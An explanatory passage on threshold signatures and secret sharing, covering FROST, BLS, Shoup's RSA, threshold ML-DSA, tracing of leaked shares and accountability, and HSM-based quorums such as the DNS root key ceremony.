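Each holder adds up her own column to get her share. The three shares lie on the line 42 + 10x, the sum of the three original lines, so the private key is 42. The holders have also published 16^20, 16^30 and 16^89, which are 365, 262 and 30. Anyone can multiply these to get the public key, 25, which is 16^42.

If a number fails its check, the recipient complains publicly. The sender must then publish a correct number, or the group leaves out his contribution. One holder's weak random-number generator also does less harm than a single dealer's would. Even if everyone could guess holder 1's 20, the key would still be as unpredictable as the other two numbers.

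The last person to publish can cheat. In a group where everyone must sign, he could wait for 365 and 262, then publish a value that cancels them and leaves a public key whose private key he already knows. The key-generation protocol introduced with FROST prevents this by requiring each participant to prove that he knows the exponent of the value he publishes, which the cheater would not know.

Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of their FROST specification, except for an appendix that describes a trusted dealer. An institution can therefore use FROST for every signature even if one person held the whole key when it was generated. Outsiders who care about this should ask how the institution generated the key.

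### How FROST produces a signature

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are the easiest kind to share. A single signer with private key s picks a random number r, called a nonce, to use once only. She computes R = g^r and then a challenge, c = H(R, PK, m), where PK is her public key and m is the message. H is a hash function, a public formula that turns any data into a number nobody can predict without running it. Her signature is R together with z = r + cs. To verify it, anyone can check that

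g^z = R × PK^c.

The hash forces her to fix R before she learns c. Someone who knew c in advance could pick any z and compute an R that fits, without the private key.

The formula for z only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers, so several holders can each compute part of it. In FROST, each signer uses two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ. A coordinator, which can be an ordinary server, passes messages between the signers and holds no secrets.

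In round one, each signer sends the coordinator commitments to her two nonces. In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments, B. Each signer computes a binding factor for every participant, then the group's R, the challenge and finally her own signature share. The coordinator adds up the signature shares. Here sᵢ is a signer's share of the key, and λᵢ is her Lagrange coefficient, which is 50 for holder 1 and 48 for holder 3 when those two sign together.

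| Step | Formula | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonces, kept private | dᵢ, eᵢ | 12, 7 | 31, 20 |
| Nonce commitments | Dᵢ = g^dᵢ, Eᵢ = g^eᵢ | 58, 171 | 302, 365 |
| Binding factor | ρᵢ = H₁(PK, m, B, i) | 5 | 9 |
| Group commitment | R = product of all Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ | 55 | 55 |
| Challenge | c = H₂(R, PK, m) | 11 | 11 |
| Signature share | zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ + λᵢsᵢc | 32 | 9 |

The binding factors and the challenge are invented, since real hash functions produce much longer numbers. The signature is R = 55 and z = 32 + 9 = 41. A verifier computes 16^41 and 55 × 25^11 and gets 269 for both. Neither holder has revealed her share, and nobody has computed the private key, 42.

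If the result fails this test, the coordinator can check each share separately against that holder's public share, PKᵢ = g^sᵢ:

g^zᵢ = Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ × PKᵢ^(λᵢc).

If holder 3 had sent 12 instead of 9, only her equation would fail. Cryptographers call this property identifiable abort, because signing stops but the group learns who caused the failure. It doesn't cover a holder who sends nothing. The specification leaves detecting her absence to the application, and nobody can tell from silence whether she refused or lost her connection. Either way, the coordinator has to start again with other signers, because FROST can't produce a signature unless every selected signer responds.

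Nonces need as much care as the key. A holder who answers three different challenges with the same two nonces gives an attacker three equations from which to solve for both nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and her key share, sᵢ. The specification therefore requires signers to delete nonces after use and forbids deriving them from the message by a fixed formula, which some single-signer schemes do. An administrator could still cause the same failure accidentally by restoring a signing machine from a backup made between the two rounds.

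### Why the binding factor is needed

A simpler scheme would give each signer one nonce, rᵢ, and have her reply with rᵢ + λᵢsᵢc. This would be safe if the group finished each signature before starting the next. But *On the (in)security of ROS*, by Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, shows how an attacker can forge signatures in such schemes by keeping many sessions open at once.

Suppose holder 3 is dishonest. He opens 256 sessions with holder 1 and collects her 256 commitments before sending any of his own. His commitment affects the challenge, so trying two commitments in each session gives him two possible challenges to choose from. He then combines her commitments, each raised to a weight he has calculated, into the R of a signature on a message she has never seen. Hashing this R with his message gives the challenge he has to match.

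He has chosen the weights so that switching to the second option raises the weighted total of the challenges by 1 in session 1, 2 in session 2, 4 in session 3, and so on. Every 256-bit number is a sum of such powers of two, so some set of choices gives the total he needs. He sends the commitments for those choices, and holder 1 answers all 256 requests honestly. He then adds up her answers using the same weights, which gives him the missing part of his forgery.

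Benhamouda and colleagues ran the attack on blind Schnorr signatures, a related scheme in which the signer does not see the message. It took a few seconds on a 256-bit elliptic curve. They list the original version of FROST among the affected threshold schemes. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) reduced the required number of open sessions to 192.

The binding factor ρ in the current version stops this attack. It is a hash of the message and everybody's commitments, so holder 1's effective nonce, d + eρ, changes whenever holder 3 changes his commitment. Holder 3 can no longer prepare two challenges for one fixed nonce. Each time he switches an option to reach his target, he changes the R he is trying to forge with, which changes the target.

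The binding factor matters most where no human watches each request. A server that signs automatically could have 192 sessions open within a second, while a group that meets in one room a few times a year and signs one document at a time would probably never have that many.

### BLS and RSA

FROST needs two rounds of messages, but the signers can complete the first round before they know what they will sign. Bellare, Crites and colleagues wrote in 2022 that interest was converging on schemes with little interaction, and named FROST and BLS as the representative examples.

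A BLS signature is simply h^s, where h is the message hashed to a point on a special elliptic curve. Each holder sends h raised to her own share. With holders 1 and 3 from the example, anyone can compute

(h^52)^50 × (h^72)^48 = h^42

and the signature is complete. The holders use no nonces and never need to communicate with each other. Verification uses a pairing, a function that lets anyone check that the exponent in the signature is the same as the one in the public key, without learning it.

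RSA signatures also raise the hashed message to a secret power. But arithmetic on the exponents is modulo a number that must stay secret, so the holders cannot do the division that Lagrange coefficients, which are fractions, require. Victor Shoup's scheme, published in 2000, removes the fractions by multiplying the coefficients by n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is the number of holders. For holders 1, 3 and 5 of five, multiplying by 120 turns the coefficients 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8 into 225, −150 and 45. Combining the holders' results then gives a known power of the signature, from which a short public calculation recovers the signature.

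| | FROST | Threshold BLS | Shoup's threshold RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds when signing | Two, one of them possible in advance | One | One |
| Signature size | 64 bytes on a 256-bit curve | 48 or 96 bytes | 384 bytes for a 3072-bit key |
| How to find a false share | Check against the holder's public share | Same, using a pairing | Check a proof sent with the share |
| If one signer drops out | Start again with a new group | Use any other valid share | Use any other valid share |
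| Creating the key without a dealer | Practical | Practical | Possible but laborious |

BLS looks best in most rows, but relying parties must be able to verify its signatures, and much existing software accepts only RSA and the more common elliptic-curve signatures. An institution whose relying parties already use RSA can adopt Shoup's scheme without asking any of them to change. But the institution will probably need a dealer, so it has to trust whoever ran the key generation.

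Because all three schemes produce ordinary signatures, the institution can replace a holder or change the threshold without telling relying parties. But nobody can tell from the signature 55, 41 whether holders 1 and 3 made it or holders 1 and 2. Identifiable abort doesn't help, because it finds the holder who disrupted a signature, not the holders who completed one they should have refused. The coordinator's log shows who took part, but only for requests that went through the coordinator, and a dishonest coordinator can delete the log. Some newer schemes let a designated party trace the signers while outsiders still can't identify them.

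### Why threshold ECDSA went wrong

ECDSA, the signature scheme Bitcoin has used since its launch, is much harder to share. Its formula divides by the nonce, then multiplies the result by the private key. The holders therefore have to multiply secret numbers that none of them knows in full. They usually do this by exchanging encrypted values, and since nobody can inspect the contents, each holder also has to prove that the values she sent are well formed.

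Programmers have repeatedly got these proofs wrong. Verichains, a blockchain security company, surveyed implementations of threshold ECDSA and identified three attacks that could recover the private key, depending on the flaw. Typical mistakes are leaving out a check, repeating a proof too few times to save computing time, or hashing a list of values in a way that lets two different lists give the same result. A dishonest participant can then send a malformed value and learn something about the other holders' shares from how their machines respond. In the worst cases, the participant recovers the whole key without meeting the threshold.

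The repairs restored the missing checks, the full number of repetitions and an unambiguous encoding of lists before hashing. They cannot protect a key that someone has already extracted, so its owner also has to switch to a new one.

### Post-quantum signatures and NIST's call

A large quantum computer could break every scheme described so far. The main replacement for signatures is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised as FIPS 204. It relies on lattice problems, which involve finding a solution in small numbers to a system of equations. Its central formula, z = r + cs, looks like Schnorr's, but here z has to be small. It must also reveal nothing about s, so the signer checks each attempt and starts again if the numbers fall in the wrong range.

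Sharing makes both conditions difficult to meet. Nobody knows the whole of s, so nobody can run the check alone, and publishing failed attempts can leak information. Lagrange coefficients add to the difficulty because they are usually large. De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026), in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures*, describe an attack on the naive version in which someone who collects enough of one holder's partial signatures, made with different groups of co-signers, can solve for her share.

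One remedy is to hide the secret with a large amount of random noise. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), this makes signatures about 17 kilobytes long, roughly five times the normal size, and standard software no longer accepts them. Standard signatures are already long. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists them at 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level.

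Another remedy uses the idea behind the padlocks in Shamir's puzzle. The key is a plain sum of small random pieces, so no large coefficients are needed. There is one piece for every group that is one person short of the threshold, and everyone outside that group gets it. A 5-of-7 scheme has 35 pieces, of which each holder keeps 15, but a 6-of-11 scheme has 462 pieces. De Sclavis and colleagues note that this method also allows partial signatures to be checked to find a disruptive holder, which is harder in schemes that hide the partial signatures behind random masks.

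The holders can also run the range check jointly on their shares and keep the standard signature format. *TALUS* (Kao, 2026) attributes the many rounds of messages in earlier compatible schemes to this check, which those schemes repeat at every attempt, and proposes a way to avoid it.

TALUS is one of three threshold ML-DSA schemes in NIST's call, along with Mithril and Quorus. The TALUS and Mithril teams say that patents may apply to their designs. The call has attracted 60 preview write-ups, including FROST and threshold versions of BLS and ECDSA, and NIST held the last preview talks on 13 October 2026. Full submissions come next, each with a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents, but NIST had not set deadlines when it last updated its page. The public analysis that follows will lead to a report, which Brandão and Peralta say may include recommendations for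 future processes. Even a favourable report would not make a scheme a standard. FROST is not a standard either, since its specification comes from a research group and describes itself as "not a standard".

An institution that wants shared post-quantum signing today can instead use a multisignature, in which each holder has a separate ML-DSA key. Three signatures take 9,927 bytes at the middle security level, but they use the published standard unmodified.

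### What AI found in 2026

The choice became more urgent in the second half of 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind signatures. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the attack reduced the operations needed to break the smallest test version from about 2^64 to 2^38, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's process. NIST's list of threshold previews still includes Kettle, a threshold version of HAWK, with a write-up dated 19 September.

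ML-DSA has held up much better. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which describes a new quantum attack on ML-DSA and the related encryption standard, ML-KEM. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a review panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations and found no new attack using ordinary computers.

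The news for older schemes is worse. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have not named the algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

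Outsiders disagree about what to infer from the findings. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was briefed on them, advised people to assume that they affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves (post quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the National Security Agency's accompanying advice as a sign that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than believed, because the agency still accepts a larger curve and RSA for root keys. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified those choices.

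FROST's specification offers five combinations of curve and hash function. Three of them, including the recommended one, use the curves Valsorda worries about, and a fourth uses another 256-bit curve. If he is right, the security proofs for FROST remain correct but prove much less, because they depend on discrete logarithms on those curves being hard to compute. An attacker who can compute them needs no shares, so this single failure defeats the whole scheme, whether the threshold is 2-of-3 or 15-of-21.

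Prince's warning seems reason enough not to create a long-lived root key on a 256-bit curve now. Martin reports that the review panel recommended using the highest security level a system supports and combining schemes based on different mathematics. For a shared signing key, that could mean requiring both a threshold signature and a set of ML-DSA signatures, so that a forger would have to break both.

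### What the holders think they are signing

Even in a flawless scheme, a valid signature shows only that enough shares were used on a particular message. An attacker who alters the program that displays requests could show five holders a routine certificate renewal while sending their machines a certificate for the attacker's own key to sign. If all five approve, the signature is valid. Raising the threshold to seven would not help if all seven holders read the request through the same program.

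Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check their input, so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Their examples are a payment system in which each participant confirms that the transaction is well formed and that the people concerned intended it, and a web server whose signers ask for the raw data before they accept its hash. In FROST, signers normally receive the whole message, but an application may send only a hash to save space. Signers then cannot read the message and have to trust whoever computed the hash.

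An institution can reduce the risk by giving holders independently written programs that each decode the message, and by allowing only a few fixed types of message. This works well for a root key that signs a short list of other keys in a set format. For a software update with millions of lines of code, a holder can usually confirm at most that the hash matches the one the developers published, and must rely on others to have read the code.

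## Identifying which keyholders acted or leaked

Suppose a certificate turns up with a valid signature from a 3-of-5 group, and nobody admits to approving it. Three holders may have signed it together, or an outsider may have bought or stolen three shares and signed it alone. The institution needs to know who took part in the first case and whose shares got out in the second. These are separate technical problems, and Shamir's scheme and standard threshold signatures don't solve either of them.

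A standard threshold signature looks the same whichever holders made it. A share offered for sale belongs to a particular holder, but it doesn't prove that she leaked it, because others may be able to compute it. In the earlier example, where the shares were 55, 74, 2, 33 and 70, any three holders can work out the whole curve. Holders 1, 3 and 5 could therefore have computed holder 2's share, 74, and sold it to incriminate her. The dealer, who chose the curve, could have done the same.

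### Signatures that name the signers

Adding a list of names to each threshold signature doesn't prove who signed. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, pointed out that in a 3-of-6 scheme, holders a, b and c could sign but list d, e and f. A higher threshold helps only a little. In a 5-of-7 scheme, any two groups of five share at least three members, so a false list would include at least three real signers, but nobody could tell which ones they were.

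Their own scheme gives every holder a separate key pair. The signers agree on a list S of who will sign, and each picks a nonce rᵢ. R is the product of the commitments g^rᵢ, and the challenge is c = H(R, m, S). Each signer replies with rᵢ + csᵢ, where sᵢ is her private key, and the replies add up to z. If the list names holders 1, 3 and 5, the verifier checks

g^z = R × (PK₁ × PK₃ × PK₅)^c.

The others can't produce a z that passes this check without holder 3's private key, so they can't list her as a signer in place of one of themselves. The signature is as long as a single person's, plus the list of signers. The relying party needs every holder's public key and a rule about which lists to accept, such as "any three holders" or "the chief executive, or three senior vice-presidents". Sigstore's separate signatures serve the same purpose but take up more space.

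Because the list of signers goes into the hash, each signer knows in advance who will share responsibility with her. Micali and colleagues considered a looser arrangement in which a clerk collects signatures and then decides which to include. The clerk could protect a friend by including the friend's signature only when there were too few others.

Micali and colleagues thought the anonymity of ordinary threshold signatures could encourage cheating. In their view, a company's senior officers would more often enrich themselves by signing away its assets if they had a mathematical guarantee that nobody could identify them.

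### Signatures that only a tracer can attribute

Publishing the signers' names also gives information to attackers. If a company splits its web server's key among several machines, an accountable signature shows how many of them an attacker has to break into and which ones are online. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) presents a scheme that hides this from everyone except a tracer with a special key. A combiner, which does the same job as FROST's coordinator, assembles the signatures.

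| Party | What it can learn from the signatures |
|---|---|
| Public | That a signature is valid, but not the threshold or who signed |
| Signers | Which signatures they helped to make, but not who made the others, even if all the signers pool their keys |
| Combiner | Who signed each message that it handled |
| Tracer | Who made any valid signature |

The efficient version starts with an accountable signature like the one above, made of R and z. The combiner publishes R unencrypted, because it is a random-looking number that reveals nothing about the signers, and encrypts z so that only the tracer can recover g^z. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted z completes a valid signature by some set of holders and that the set is as large as the threshold, which the public key contains only in encrypted form. The proof convinces a verifier of this without revealing anything else.

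To trace a signature, the tracer recovers g^z and looks for the set of holders whose public keys satisfy the verification equation. In a 5-of-7 scheme, there are only 21 sets to try. Every signature that passes verification contains this evidence, so it can't go missing as a coordinator's log can. The tracing key can therefore stay in a safe until someone needs it. A thief who stole both the tracer's and the combiner's keys could learn who had signed, but could not forge a signature or frame anyone.

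For seven holders, such a signature is about a kilobyte, compared with 64 bytes for FROST. A second version is much shorter for large groups. The bigger obstacle for a root key is that relying parties need new software to check the proof.

### Tracing a leaked share

In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021) imagine a data collector who advertises $100 for each share of a client's secret. Sellers first run their shares through a function that removes identifying information. A struggling server company might accept, since the client couldn't prove in court that the processed share came from the company rather than from the client's own records.

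Their scheme removes this excuse by building each share around random strings that only its holder knows. The dealer keeps a scrambled version of each string, which lets her check a string but not recover it. If an investigator can extract one of these strings from the collector's software, that string must have come from its holder. The investigator needs the processed shares as well as the software, and the shares are very long, at least 65,536 bits each for a 256-bit secret.

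In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) cut the length of each share to twice that of the secret, or 512 bits for a 256-bit secret. They assume that a group of leakers smaller than the threshold sells a reconstruction box, a program that contains their shares and outputs the secret once the buyer supplies enough others. The tracer feeds the program made-up shares and studies its outputs, without reading its code, which its makers may have scrambled.

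The scheme is Shamir's, except that each holder has a random, secret position on the curve. Suppose the curve is still 42 + 10x + 3x² modulo 97, but the five positions are 12, 23, 38, 61 and 80. Holders 2 and 4, at positions 23 and 61, sell a box containing their shares, 16 and 78. The box needs one more share to work.

The tracer invents a share with position 1 and value 0, and the box outputs 28. She changes the value to 1, and it outputs 60. Neither answer is the secret, but the difference of 32 is the Lagrange coefficient for position 1. If the positions inside the box are a and b, the coefficient for position x is

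a/(a − x) × b/(b − x).

Its reciprocal, (a − x)(b − x)/ab, equals zero only when x is a or b. The tracer repeats the test at two more positions.

| Position tried | Difference between the two answers | Reciprocal, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 94 |
| 2 | 20 | 34 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 |

These three points determine the curve 1 + 24x + 69x², whose zeros, 23 and 61, identify the two leakers. The tracer has found them without knowing the secret. Because Shamir's scheme has perfect secrecy, the leakers' box cannot distinguish her invented share from a real one.

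A box that sometimes gives wrong answers takes more work to trace, because the tracer must collect many points and use an error-correcting method to find the right curve. For two leakers and a box that works half the time, the settings suggested by Boneh and colleagues require 65,536 pairs of queries at a common security level, which a program can run automatically.

### Protecting innocent holders

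A tracing scheme must also provide non-imputability, which means that nobody can produce a convincing proof against an innocent holder. In the example, the tracer could frame holder 1 if she had a list of everyone's position, so she gets only a scrambled version of each one, computed with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Her evidence is the numbers 23 and 61. A judge applies the function to them and compares the results with the scrambled positions on record for holders 2 and 4. Real positions have to be far larger than 97, or a dishonest tracer could find them by trying every number.

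Boneh and colleagues proved that a tracer can't frame a holder, even with the help of all the other holders. Their proof doesn't cover the dealer, who chose the positions and could present any of them as evidence. Goyal and colleagues prevent such framing by having the dealer and each holder create the share in a joint computation, so that the dealer never sees the holder's strings. Boneh and colleagues' newer scheme could use a similar protocol.

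Traceable shares also become less reliable as evidence once holders use them. To rebuild the secret, holders have to enter their positions as well as their values, and anyone who sees a position can later use it as false evidence. Traceable shares therefore suit a backup that nobody has opened. After a recovery, the institution should either issue new shares or stop treating the old positions as proof.

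### When the box can recognise a test

The tracing method fails if the box can distinguish invented shares from real ones. Feldman's commitments let holders check the dealer's honesty, but they could also let the box test every share it received and reject the tracer's. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict the Provenance Paradox and proposes a scheme meant to provide both public checking and tracing. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) also combines the two.

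This problem is worse for signing keys. The proof by Boneh and colleagues assumes that the leakers know nothing about the secret except their shares, but anyone can look up the public key that matches a private signing key. A box could rebuild a candidate private key, compute its public key and output nothing unless that matched the published one, so invented shares would produce no output. An institution that wants traceable shares of a root key should ask whether the scheme's proof still holds when the public key is known.

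Sellers could also offer an online service that can remember earlier queries and shut down when it detects a suspicious pattern. Boneh and colleagues have a second scheme, based on Blakley's planes, that needs only one correct answer. The tracer uses this answer to compute a point, then identifies the holders whose planes pass through it. The tracing key reveals more than the first scheme's, because it lets the tracer check guesses at the secret. There may be no complete solution. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) studies tracing whose security doesn't depend on limited computing power, and proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries.

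Researchers have also extended tracing to more complicated access rules, such as requiring two people from each of two organisations. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) adapts the reconstruction-box approach to such rules, and *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) also studies them.

### When enough holders collude

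None of these secret-sharing schemes can trace a group that reaches the threshold. Three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme can rebuild the secret and sell it, and the secret carries no trace of who sold it. Tracing therefore deters one or two holders from selling, but they can avoid being traced by recruiting a third.

Decryption keys allow a stronger defence because the holders can have different keys that all work on the same ciphertext. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2024), Boneh, Partap and Rotem consider sealed-bid auctions, elections and blockchains that keep transactions encrypted until their order is final. In each case, someone who wants to read the data early might pay the keyholders for a decoder, a program that decrypts without their help.

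One way to identify leakers builds on traitor tracing, a technique for finding subscribers who leak the keys to encrypted broadcasts. In one form, each subscriber is assigned a different long string of 0s and 1s, and each digit determines which of two small keys she gets. To examine a decoder built from leaked keys, a tracer sends it malformed ciphertexts that only one of the two keys can decrypt, which reveals its string one digit at a time. The strings come from a fingerprinting code, so even if colluders mix theirs, the result still identifies at least one of them. The threshold version needed a new kind of encryption because no holder should be able to decrypt alone. It has short ciphertexts but large key shares.

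A decoder built by fewer keyholders than the threshold can be harder to trace than one built by enough holders to meet it. Suppose the decoder works only when the buyer supplies exactly the missing number of decryption shares, none of them from the traitors who built it. The tracer doesn't know which holders to avoid. With 900 holders, a threshold of 300 and 150 traitors, a random choice of 150 holders would avoid all the traitors about once in 13 trillion tries. Boneh and colleagues show that tracing is impossible in such cases, although the tracer can still confirm a suspicion about a particular group. An institution with seven keyholders doesn't have this problem, because the tracer can try every combination. If two of them build such a decoder under a 5-of-7 threshold, there are only 35 sets of three holders to try, and the decoder will work with the ten sets that exclude both traitors.

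Instead of giving the buyer a decoder, colluders could also decrypt messages for the buyer through an anonymous service, which can stop answering at the first sign of a test. Boneh and colleagues think that many buyers would refuse this offer, because the sellers would see each decrypted message first and could exploit it themselves. For signing keys, an accountable scheme handles such a service better, because every signature the service sells identifies the signers.

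More sophisticated colluders could have their machines compute the secret, or a useful fact about it, without showing one another their shares. Dziembowski and colleagues proposed secret sharing with snitching to deter this. In their scheme, an unauthorised attempt to reconstruct the secret produces a proof that a participant can submit to have the others punished, for example through an automatic fine on a blockchain. They assume that some calculations are easy on one machine but impractical for people who distrust each other to perform jointly on several, so at least one colluder will obtain the proof. The threat works best on strangers who would betray each other for money, while holders under orders from the same government might all keep quiet.

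### What a trace proves

Even perfect evidence shows only whose key or share was used, not who used it. In the web-server example, Boneh and Komlo suggest using the tracing key to find which machines an attacker compromised. Tracing would give the same result if the machines' administrators had sold their keys. This kind of evidence would also have made the kidnapping victims in the Northern Bank robbery look guilty. Non-imputability protects a holder from a made-up proof, but not from a genuine one that exists because a thief copied her share.

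An institution should therefore treat a trace as grounds for an inquiry, not as a verdict. Some blockchains automatically confiscate deposits from the operators who validate transactions when there is evidence of misconduct. This gives honest operators a strong reason to protect their keys, and may be reasonable for companies that earn fees and accept the risk in advance. It would be harder to recruit volunteers for a root key if they could lose their savings or reputation because of one stolen laptop.

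Tracing also cannot begin until someone notices the forged signature or obtains the box. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the client might get the evidence by buying it, through the police, or from a collector secretly working for her. If a buyer uses a box once and deletes it, the client has nothing to examine. By the time a trace succeeds, the buyer may have read the files, or relying parties may have accepted the false certificate. Goyal and colleagues therefore describe tracing as a deterrent, not as foolproof security.

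### Who holds the tracing key

With private accountability, whoever has the tracing key can see which keyholders took part in each signature, including signatures nobody disputes. A chairman could use it to identify and remove the holders who had approved something he opposed. The institution can destroy the key, which makes all the signatures permanently anonymous, or publish it, which lets anyone identify the signers. To keep both options open, it has to keep control of the key.

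*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises the original scheme for placing no limits on the tracer, and adds witnesses to the tracing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, divide both combining and tracing among several parties. To trace leaked shares, Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Public Tracing*, replace the private tracing key with a procedure that a threshold of the parties carry out together and anyone can verify.

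Boneh and Komlo also suggest secret-sharing the tracing key. If the signers hold these shares, the culprits may block the investigation. Suppose the same five people hold the signing key and the tracing key, both with a threshold of three. If three of them sign something fraudulent, the other two can't trace it without help from a culprit. Lowering the tracing threshold to two would solve this, but any two holders could then secretly trace the others' signatures. It seems better to give the tracing key to people who can't sign, such as auditors or a court-appointed trustee.

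### Anonymity and pressure

Anonymity can protect holders who do their job under pressure. Suppose a 5-of-7 group signs a notice withdrawing trust from a government's certificates. If the signature lists the signers, that government learns which five people to arrest or dismiss. The list also identifies the two who didn't sign, and supporters of the notice could put pressure on them.

Someone who bribes or threatens a holder can use a list of signers to check that she did as she was told, and can pay or punish her accordingly. Secret ballots exist partly to prevent this. Private accountability hides the list, but signers can still recognise a signature they helped to make. A holder who learned R during signing could send it to the person bribing her before the signature was published, as proof that she took part. Boneh and Komlo note that the combiner can prevent signers from recognising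 the result by altering R with a random factor, though they leave the details to future work.

However, anonymity gives limited protection when there are only a few holders and their names are known. If outsiders know the seven members of a 5-of-7 group and nothing else about a signature, each member has a 71% chance of having signed it. A ruthless government could punish all seven. If everyone must sign, as in the cryptologists' original 3-of-3 election, there is no anonymity. When holders have to meet in one room, the people present know who took part, even if the signature doesn't reveal it.

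The right choice depends on what the institution most needs to prevent. Public naming suits a key that holders could misuse for profit and that signs only routine documents, since an honest signer of such documents has little to fear from being named. Private accountability is better when holders may have to sign decisions that powerful people will resent, provided that relying parties can adopt new software and the institution can trust someone outside the group with the tracing key. Full anonymity makes sense mainly when the institution fears retaliation against its holders more than betrayal by them.

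## Hardware security modules

Many institutions keep their root key whole inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs with it internally. Several people have to unlock the device together. The root of the Domain Name System (DNS) works this way. Its Key Signing Key (KSK) is the top key in DNSSEC, the system of digital signatures that lets computers check that DNS answers are authentic. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) at two secure sites, one in the eastern United States and one in the western.

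An HSM creates the key itself, using a built-in source of random numbers. A connected computer sends it data and gets back a signature. No command outputs the private key unencrypted, and in the most protective models, breaking into the case erases the key. An attacker who gets into a laptop can copy a key file without anyone noticing, but to extract a key from an HSM, he normally has to steal the device. However, an attacker who controls the connected computer while the HSM is unlocked can have it sign a forged document without extracting the key.

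### What a certificate covers

Buyers usually compare HSMs by their rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels. Manufacturers hire accredited laboratories to test their products, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues the certificates. These are the main physical and login requirements:

| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Anyone |
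| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Anyone who proves they have the right role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; opening a cover or door erases the keys | Individuals who prove their identity |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module; breaking through them erases the keys | As level 3; the newer version also requires a second proof of identity |

FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 in 2019 and changed the requirements for some security levels. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) shows that protection or testing against extreme temperatures and voltages, formerly a level 4 requirement, is now required at level 3.

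A certificate is weaker evidence of security than buyers may assume. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) states that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The standard is meant to make an attack take more effort than the potential gain is worth. Its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. They don't include foreign intelligence agencies, which could have the most to gain from the DNS root key.

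The standard also has no requirements for a module's supply chain or its supplier's reliability or ownership. NIST's *Validated Modules* leaves these for the buyer to judge. Each certificate covers only the versions it names. Ultra Intelligence & Communications' data sheet *KeyperPLUS* (2021) lists five firmware versions under one level 4 certificate. An owner who installs a sixth version to fix a flaw is running uncertified firmware until the maker has that version added to the certificate.

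In 2017, Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, announced a flaw in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. An RSA key depends on two large secret primes, and the library had been generating primes with a hidden pattern. Anyone could recognise an affected key from its public half and, at common key lengths, compute the private half at a realistic cost, without touching the chip. Some of the affected devices had FIPS 140-2 certificates, but the certification process had not revealed the flaw. The researchers warned Infineon months before publishing, and the company corrected the library. Existing keys remained vulnerable, so their owners, including hundreds of thousands of people with Estonian identity cards, had to replace them. Because the chips kept the keys inside, as they should, owners couldn't see how the keys had been made.

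### A quorum enforced by firmware

To use the root key, three of seven Crypto Officers, who are outside volunteers, insert their credentials one at a time. The older Keyper modules take smartcards, and the newer Thales Luna modules take small USB devices called iKeys. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344. Andres Pavez, IANA's key manager, said in reply to Will Tubby's *Thales Luna Credentials questions* that the iKeys would have no PIN. Anyone with three officers' credentials and a module could therefore unlock the key. IANA keeps the modules in one safe and the credentials in another, with a separate deposit box for each officer.

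The iKeys contain pieces of an access credential, not pieces of the signing key. The module holds the whole key, and its firmware requires three officers to be present. If someone installed firmware that skipped this check, the officers' credentials might not protect the key.

A maker can reduce this danger by encrypting the stored key under the officers' credential, so that the firmware can't read it until enough of them take part. Michael StJohns, an engineer on the mailing list where Mitchell (2024) had announced the Luna, asked whether its storage mode was "a policy wrapper to the key material or a cryptographic wrapper". Pavez explained which credential ends the storage mode, but this didn't settle the question. Even with such encryption, the firmware can read the whole key once the officers unlock it, so they have to trust the firmware not to leak a copy.

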